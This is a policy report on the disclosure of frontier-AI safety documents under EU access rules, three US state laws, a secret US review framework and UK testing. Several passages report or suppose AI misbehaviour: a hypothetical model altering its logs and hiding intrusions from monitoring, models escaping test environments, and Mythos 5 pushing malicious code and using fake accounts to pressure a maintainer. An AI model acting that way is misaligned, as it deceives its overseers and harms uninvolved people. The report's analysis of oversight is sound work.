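Anjinho upheld her finding in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (7 May 2026). She replied that if a company's possible silence were a good enough reason, the Commission could never release a document written by an outsider. The Regulation requires officials to make their own assessment even when the company does reply. She thought disclosure was unlikely to destroy trust, because platforms must cooperate with the Commission or risk a fine. She also rejected the idea that users' interest in serious risks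 was private, and said the rapid arrival of new AI tools was a reason to inform the public sooner.

The Ombudsman's argument about the Commission's duty to read the document is persuasive and does not depend on any feature specific to the DSA. But the decision does not bind the Commission, and it closed the case without further disclosure. If the General Court had annulled the refusal, the Commission would have had to decide again.

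### An imagined request for a Model Report

Suppose a researcher in Lyon asks for the Model Report that describes the cyberattack test from the earlier example. The developer has signed the Code of Practice and delivered the report, and the Commission has not opened proceedings against the developer. The application is valid because the researcher lives in the EU and the Commission holds the document. The Commission must decide whether to read the report or rely on a presumption.

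In the X case, the Commission argued that a risk report becomes part of its file on the company's compliance as soon as the report arrives. It could argue the same about a Model Report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for fining AI providers, would help the Commission make the comparison with competition law. Under that regulation, only a provider that has received preliminary findings against it may see the file.

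The researcher could answer that this procedure does not apply to her request, because the report arrived through routine supervision. She could also point out that the same regulation prohibits disclosure only "in so far as" documents contain business secrets or other confidential information. That wording suggests that officials should withhold only the confidential passages, not the whole report.

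Her case would still be harder than Fanta's in one important respect. Anjinho's main objection to the presumption was that the DSA requires publication, but the AI Act does not require publication of Model Reports. Developers can also rely on the Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78. The AI Act therefore resembles the laws on mergers and State aid more closely than the DSA does.

The Commission's argument about trust would also be stronger than in the X case, because X had to file a report or risk a fine, while the Model Report comes from a voluntary code. A developer that expected its report to become public could write a vaguer one or leave the Code.

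In other respects, the researcher would have an easier case. If no proceedings were open, the Commission would have to explain how disclosure could harm an investigation that might never happen. It could not object that she was seeking the full report before its legal publication date, because the law sets no such date. Anjinho's point that officials must assess commercially sensitive information themselves applies equally to AI.

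The Commission would probably invoke the presumption anyway. Fanta told the Ombudsman that the Commission had refused two similar requests without having opened a formal DSA investigation. It is uncertain whether the General Court would accept the presumption for routine AI reports, but the Commission has a better chance than it had with X's report because there is no duty to publish them.

If the Commission did read the Model Report, it should reach different conclusions about different parts. The table shows a plausible outcome.

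| Part of the report | Main ground for refusal | Could a public interest override it? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results already in the system card | None | Not needed | Release |
| Number of networks the model broke into, and the scoring rule | Commercial interests, weakly | Yes | Release |
| Reasons for considering the risks acceptable | Commercial interests | Yes | Partial release |
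| Development plans for the next six months | Commercial interests | Yes, but rarely | Refusal |
| Specific weaknesses in the safeguards | Public security | No | Refusal |
| Detailed methods from tests on biological weapons | Public security | No | Refusal |

Even the limited release in the table would be useful because it would include the 36% figure that the system card left out. Readers could see from that figure how much the card had understated the risk of repeated attacks, and it would be little help to an attacker on its own.

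The development plans would be much harder to obtain. In March 2026, Anjinho upheld the Commission's refusal to release a mining company's application for special status under the EU's raw materials law. The Commission had claimed a general presumption in that case too, but it had also examined the documents. Anjinho's staff found detailed information about the company's strategy and expertise throughout them. A developer's plans for its next model would be at least as sensitive. The Commission can therefore still withhold everything after an individual assessment, but it has to give reasons that someone else can check.

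The public security exception would be a new obstacle, because the Commission did not rely on it against Fanta. Refusal would be right for the most dangerous passages, but officials might apply the exception too broadly, for example by withholding a whole chapter on biological weapons when only the laboratory methods are dangerous. The researcher could not argue that the public interest outweighs the harm, and a court would give the Commission considerable latitude.

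To obtain the commercial passages, she would need a more specific argument than the general value of transparency. She might argue that electricity companies need to know what kinds of network the model can break into so they can fix the relevant weaknesses first. The Commission could reply that it can warn those companies directly. She would have a stronger argument if she wanted to test the developer's reasons for releasing the model, because a warning would not let anyone outside the Commission examine those reasons.

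A request would be less likely to succeed if the Commission had opened proceedings against the developer. Under the 2024 rules, proceedings remain ongoing until nobody can challenge the closing decision in court, which can take years. The Office's demands for information from OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 do not necessarily mean it has opened proceedings, but the Commission could cite these inquiries as a reason to withhold related documents.

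An applicant could improve her chances by asking only for the test results and the justification for releasing the model, and expressly excluding technical plans and dangerous methods. If the Commission refuses, it must normally list the categories of documents it is withholding in enough detail for her to contest the decision. She might learn from this list that a Model Report exists, which outsiders often cannot establish from what the developer publishes. She could also apply again after a relevant change, such as the end of an investigation.

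### Environmental information

Commercial secrecy is a weaker ground for refusing a request when the document contains information about the environment. The Aarhus Regulation applies the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on access to such information, to EU institutions. The Commission must consider the public interest in environmental information when it assesses a request. If the information relates to emissions into the environment, the law presumes that the public interest overrides commercial interests. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* summarises the principle as giving transparency priority over business concerns.

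The mining case shows how narrow the stronger rule can be. The environmental information in the documents was general and lacked specific details about foreseeable emissions, so Anjinho weighed the public interest in the usual way and found it insufficient. But she rejected the Commission's suggestion that emissions figures would be hypothetical because the company's application had failed, since the mine might still go ahead.

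For AI, the most relevant figure is the energy used to train a model. It probably counts as environmental information, but it is less clear that it relates to emissions. A data centre's diesel generators emit pollutants on site, but most of the emissions from its electricity supply occur at power stations elsewhere. An applicant would have a stronger claim to a document that included the developer's own estimate of carbon emissions. The Commission may not hold the energy figures at all, because the AI Office receives them only on request.

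A dispute over data centres could clarify how far companies can keep such figures secret. A 2024 EU law requires operators to report their energy and water use but bars the Commission and national governments from disclosing the figures for individual sites. The secrecy clause followed lobbying by the technology industry, according to Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*. Ten legal scholars told the outlet that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention. The Commission denied copying the industry's wording, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (April 2026).

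According to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Convention in late September 2026, accusing the Commission of building a "wall of silence" around the industry. The Convention's compliance committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible.

According to totals published by the Commission, Europe's data centres used 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The training run estimated earlier would be less than 0.03% of that and impossible to identify from the total. From the summer of 2027, a label will grade data centres from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power. Lighthouse Reports objects that the label will not disclose total consumption. A large data centre could get a good grade for efficiency without the public learning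 how much electricity it uses.

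## What do California, New York and Illinois publish, and what do they withhold?

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish more about severe risks than the EU does, but give the public no right to request the rest. Developers must publish their Frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models used in-house go only to state authorities. All three states exempt these documents from their public-records laws. The exemptions contain no public-interest test like the one the researcher in Lyon could have invoked for some passages.

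Only California's law, SB 53, is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's codified text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but some of its main duties start only in 2028.

### Which models and risks the laws cover

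The three laws share most of their definitions. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The data centre in the earlier example would need almost four months to perform that many operations. The count includes any fine-tuning the developer does afterwards.

Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish some basic facts about each model, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act set penalties for breaking these duties only for large developers.

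The laws cover "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The list does not include large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, which signatories of the EU Code must always assess.

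### What developers publish in California

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a Framework on its website describing its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models in-house. The developer must review the Framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

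SB 53 requires publication without the EU Code's condition that it be "necessary", but it leaves the content largely to the developer. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must comply with their own Frameworks or risk a penalty, which gives them a reason to avoid precise commitments.

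The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its Framework. It can put all of this in a system card. Models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one are not exempt, but the developer's own Framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

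SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the removed material for five years. They don't have to send that material to the state, so the Attorney General would presumably have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit.

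The redaction rule is much less useful for transparency reports, because these need to contain only summaries. A developer can leave a detail out of a summary without having to redact it or explain the omission. In the earlier cyberattack example, the system card's line about a 6% success rate would probably count as a summary of the result, although the model broke into 36% of the networks.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could argue that the 6% figure is misleading on its own, but would first have to find out about the 36% figure. The developer could then invoke the law's defence for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

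### What only the state receives

Developers submit two kinds of document to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They submit them confidentially through a portal that members of the public can also use to report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must restrict these reports to staff with a specific need to know.

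All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
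- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, whether it was connected with internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The EU Code requires much more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Even a complete file at Cal OES could therefore have too little detail to explain why an incident occurred.

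The California Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries, or employees' reports to the state about dangers at their company. Cal OES or the Attorney General may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Lawmakers may therefore receive redacted copies, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out. SB 53 does not list internal-use summaries among the reports that Cal OES may share.

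The California Constitution requires lawmakers to justify limits on public access to official records. The justification in SB 53 is that publishing these reports could endanger the public or make it harder to respond to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unpatched weakness, but the exemption also covers the date of an incident that ended a year ago, for which the reason is weak. The justification does not mention trade secrets, although the rules on redaction and on sharing reports with other officials do.

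From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It sends the report to the Legislature and the Governor and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The report does not include internal-use summaries. The Attorney General produces a similar report on employees' warnings.

Federal rules could reduce what California receives. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting standard as equivalent to its own, and developers may then follow that standard instead, even if it does not require them to report to California. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so such a contract could in principle stop a developer from publishing information that the state would otherwise require it to publish.

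### What New York changes

New York's RAISE Act has followed SB 53 closely since lawmakers amended it in early 2026. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopt California's rules on transparency reports and redactions. They require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects in their Frameworks, which may make it harder to satisfy the law with general statements.

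In New York, the reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers send it summaries of internal-use assessments every three months unless it agrees to a different schedule, while in California they can set the schedule themselves. New York developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

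The office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. New York's public-records law covers neither kind of document. (The exemption for internal-use reports refers to section 1421 of the Act, while the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error. An applicant could try to exploit it, but the Act also calls for confidential submission, so a court would probably uphold the secrecy.)

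New York's annual reports start in January 2028, a year after California's, but can contain more. Besides aggregated incident data, the office may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe in general terms what it has learned from the internal-use summaries, as long as this does not compromise trade secrets or security.

The office may also consider new publication requirements, including for information after an incident, which is potentially the most important difference from California. The public-records exemption covers reports the government holds, so it should not prevent the office from ordering developers to publish their own account of what went wrong. It is unknown whether the office will use this power.

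Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The office publishes a list of those that have filed, so outsiders will at least know which companies it considers covered, or which consider themselves covered.

If developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, New York still requires them to send it copies. California does not.

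### Who reads the audits in Illinois?

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an annual independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a departure from relying only on developers' own documents and compliance reports.

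The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, without taking copies or notes.

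The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which deals with Frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer has concealed an incident. The auditor also does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak Framework.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and explain the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may again redact it.

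The auditor and the developer can therefore read the full report, but the state has no routine way to do so, which is odd for a law meant to verify what companies claim. Lawmakers evidently thought the authorities might sometimes obtain a full copy, because they exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption also covers the auditor's working papers, incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

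In other respects Illinois resembles New York. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and they need the agency's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. They do not have to publish a Framework until 2028. The duty to publish transparency reports has no separate starting date, so it should apply from January 2027. Large developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare many models.

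### The three laws beside the EU rules

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the Attorney General for incidents | AI Office |
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25, or designation |
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public from 2028, with redactions | To the AI Office; public summary under conditions |
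| Risk assessment of a released model | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary, machine-readable | Model Report to the AI Office; public summary under conditions |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on the developer's schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to another schedule | No Model Report due before market release |
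| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Access requests for confidential reports | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Possible, but refusal likely |
| Aggregated incident report | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, the first by 2029 | None under the Code |
| Removed passages | Developer describes and justifies them | Same | Same | No duty to mark them in summaries |
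| Yearly compliance audit by outsiders | Not required | Not required | From 2028 | Outside evaluators test some models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |

The Illinois penalty figures come from an earlier text of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly. The penalties in all three states are small relative to the developers' revenue. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large, a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of that revenue. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a researcher who finds a misleading transparency report can complain but cannot seek a penalty in court.

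### A severe risk in a model used only in-house

Suppose the developer in the cyberattack example builds a stronger model and lets only its own engineers use it. On 1 February 2027, testers find that it breaks into 45 of the 50 practice networks, compared with 18 for the earlier model, and that it can hide its intrusions from the company's monitoring software. The company concludes that the model poses a catastrophic risk, restricts its use and postpones the release. The company is subject to all three state laws and has signed the EU Code.

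None of the states would require a transparency report, because the company has not made the model available to anyone else. The finding would not count as a critical safety incident either, because nobody has suffered harm and the model deceived the monitoring software only in a test designed to see whether it could.

The finding would reach the states in the next internal-use summary. If the company sent its last one on 31 January, the next would be due at the end of April, almost three months after the discovery. In California, the deadline could be later if the company has chosen a longer schedule that counts as reasonable. The company might report only that the model crossed a cyber threshold and that it has restricted the model, because none of the three laws specifies how detailed the summary must be.

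In California, a few officials at Cal OES would read the summary and the public would learn nothing. New York's office could share the summary with other authorities and mention the problem in general terms in its 2028 report. The Illinois agency could also mention the problem in general terms in the report due by January 2029. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could also check whether the company had followed its Framework when it restricted the model, but readers would see that part of the audit only if it was not redacted.

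The AI Office might receive nothing. The Code requires a Model Report only when a model goes on the market, and it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only in-house, as Andrš's argument shows. If the Office learned that such a model existed, it could ask the company about it. For this kind of risk, the American states have a clear advantage over the EU, at least in what the authorities know.

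Now suppose that on 20 April the model alters its own activity logs during ordinary work to avoid the monitoring, and the company discovers this the same day. If this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is an incident even though nobody is hurt. The company must tell New York and Illinois by 23 April and California by 5 May. The first aggregated reports that could cover it are due in January 2028 in California and New York, more than eight months later, and in January 2029 in Illinois. These reports would not name the company. In the EU, the Code's deadlines depend on the harm, so the company might not have to report altered logs alone.

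### California's first year

The first official figures on what Cal OES has received are due in the aggregated report that SB 53 requires from January 2027, but readers may not learn much from them. The law does not specifically require the report to include the number of incidents developers reported, and few companies train models large enough for the law to cover. If only one or two incidents qualified in 2026, almost any detail could identify the developer, so Cal OES might have to leave out useful information to keep the report anonymous.

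A low number would also be hard to interpret, because the law defines an incident so narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake. A model that breaks into another company's computers causes a reportable incident only if the harm is catastrophic, someone dies or is injured, or the model deceives its own developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. An intrusion can be embarrassing and expensive without meeting any of these conditions.

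Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify whether companies follow their own commitments, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism is fair because, although SB 53 protects employees who warn the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, Cal OES does not routinely receive the evidence behind a transparency report.

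In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) views SB 53 more favourably, as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. But Ziosi also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to the report, the state still has to decide how detailed Frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports.

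In August 2026, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The following month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, LAist, 2026).

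The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November, after what the state described as dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. They propose wider incident reporting, state safety standards, and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California has also passed laws to create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a public registry of AI auditors.

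The recommendations are not yet law. If lawmakers widen the definition of an incident and leave the rest of SB 53 unchanged, Cal OES will receive more reports, and the public-records exemption will cover all of them.

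## What do governments disclose when they test models by agreement?

When governments test frontier models by agreement, the public learns only what the tester chooses to publish and is allowed to publish under its terms with the developer. The British government's testers have published detailed findings, including a critical report on a named model. The US government has withheld even the seven pages of rules for its newest review. Neither country has a national law requiring developers to submit models for testing, so both depend on the companies' cooperation.

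Under such an agreement, a developer lets government staff use a model, often before its release, and the two sides agree on how to protect confidential information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these gave NIST access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all frontier companies. In May 2026 NIST announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited these newer agreements when advising the White House on which developers to review.

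Testing agreements can lead to publication even when they don't require it. In December 2024, for example, the US and British testers released a joint report on their tests of OpenAI's o1 model.

### The American review framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers:

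- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's own access is subject to appropriate terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for informing the public. It also does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

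The White House completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also names Google among the companies allowed to know the details. Smaller and open-source companies were generally absent from the talks (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

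The White House does not plan to publish the framework and will give the details only to companies that take part, according to three people familiar with the discussions (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. When a reporter asked about this, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

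Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the government's review, developers or officials would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. If the account is accurate, a company near the threshold could not tell from the framework alone whether its model was covered and would have to ask.

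### Protect Democracy's request for the rules

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that investigates and litigates over the use of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless an exemption applies. The group sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

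In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text and for records of its legal basis and the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July where agencies and companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

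Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, having received no documents. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster processing of its request. The group argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so an answer on the usual timetable would come after several more secret reviews.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request on 15 September to four categories: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms that AI companies had received, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for a list of the AI companies taking part. Despite the agreement, the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

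On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and said it could not separate out any passage for release. It supplied a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the grounds for withholding it. The table follows the account in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

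| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

### Do the exemptions fit the documents?

Exemption 1 covers information the government has properly classified to protect national security. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) explained that such information must meet the criteria of Executive Order 13,526, which governs classification. For instance, an official with the power to classify must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would cause. The government says releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security".

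That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. He may have spoken loosely, or someone may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a record after a member of the public has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. A court would probably want to know when the document was classified.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats. That Act might protect what companies told the government about their partners, but it is less obvious how it would protect rules the government wrote itself. The Department of Justice, in its list of statutes that courts have accepted under Exemption 3, notes that courts have sometimes disagreed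 about whether a statute qualifies.

Exemption 5 protects certain internal government communications. Here the government invokes it for presidential communications, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. The draft executive order fits the exemption well, but the framework fits less well because the White House called it complete and went through it with outside companies. The government could answer that the framework was still open to change in August, as some attendees at the meeting seem to have believed.

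The government also claims Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information, to protect the partners' names. It says the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This is the most convincing part of the refusal. A list of organisations with early access to a model that can break into computer networks would also help anyone who wanted to steal or misuse the model.

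It is much harder to believe that no sentence in the framework's seven pages could be released. The executive order already publicly describes the framework's three functions, so repeating them would harm nobody. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material.

If the case reaches a judgment on these points, the court will make its own assessment. Judges read FOIA's exemptions narrowly and the agency must justify withholding, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado said in another case. However, judges usually give the government more latitude on national security. There appears to be no public ruling on the refusal as of early December 2026.

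### What the index reveals anyway

The index still shows that the earliest message about trusted partners dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework. The government was therefore approving partners before it had written the rules for choosing them.

The government cites only one record for its legal authority, the draft executive order, dated nine days before the president signed the final version. The draft includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The index lists no final legal opinion. The Justice Department, which did not receive a request, may have one, but the four agencies running these programmes apparently had none to list.

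The index also lists no GOLD EAGLE terms. Either the companies never received written terms, or the agencies did not find them. The clearinghouse depends on legal protections for companies that share information, and those protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. Congress therefore had to consider an extension without public terms for the programme the extension would support.

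### Why critics object to secret rules

One objection is that secrecy gives an advantage to the large companies that have seen the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology made this argument in a letter to the president on 9 September, signed by 28 organisations ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some passages, but want it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also notes that only large companies have read the rules.

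The leaked definition weakens this objection a little. If the framework excludes open models and less advanced systems, many of the absent companies have no review to prepare for. But a company catching up with the leaders needs to know when a review will apply and what it will involve. The choice of trusted partners also affects companies that do not build models. A cybersecurity firm with early access can look for weaknesses in its customers' systems weeks before a rival can.

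The other objection is that the government can pressure developers without having to account for it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the programmes a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and points to the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June. Ten days after the president signed the order, the department used export-control powers to make Anthropic block foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

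The government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. There was no public order that a customer or competitor could have challenged.

In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns. They asked what legal authority it relies on when it tells a developer, formally or informally, to change a model, including when it suggests that refusal could lead to export controls. They also asked how it records such demands and how a company can contest them. These are good questions because, after what happened in June, a developer has a strong reason to join a "voluntary" review and little reason to complain about it in public.

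The evidence for favouritism is weaker. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the administration has made companies compete for favourable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies. That record is a reason to check how the administration selects partners, but it does not show that it selected them improperly. The withheld messages might help settle this, especially if the government released its criteria and kept the names confidential.

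Governments could publish the criteria without publishing each company's test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI review with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define violations. A bank's customers can know the standards without reading its confidential files, and the same should be possible for AI.

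### What the British institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It typically tests models before their release and publishes some of its findings, including in a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its most revealing recent publications are about a failure in its own testing.

In July 2026, models in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute published an incident report and later a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute said the attack had caused no real-world harm.

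*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had done this. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

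Someone who read only the original transcript might have accepted the model's explanation that it took the people for part of the test. The repeated experiments gave the institute reason to doubt it, and publication lets other testers look for the same problem. Few of the documents described so far would give the public this much detail about why a named model behaved dangerously.

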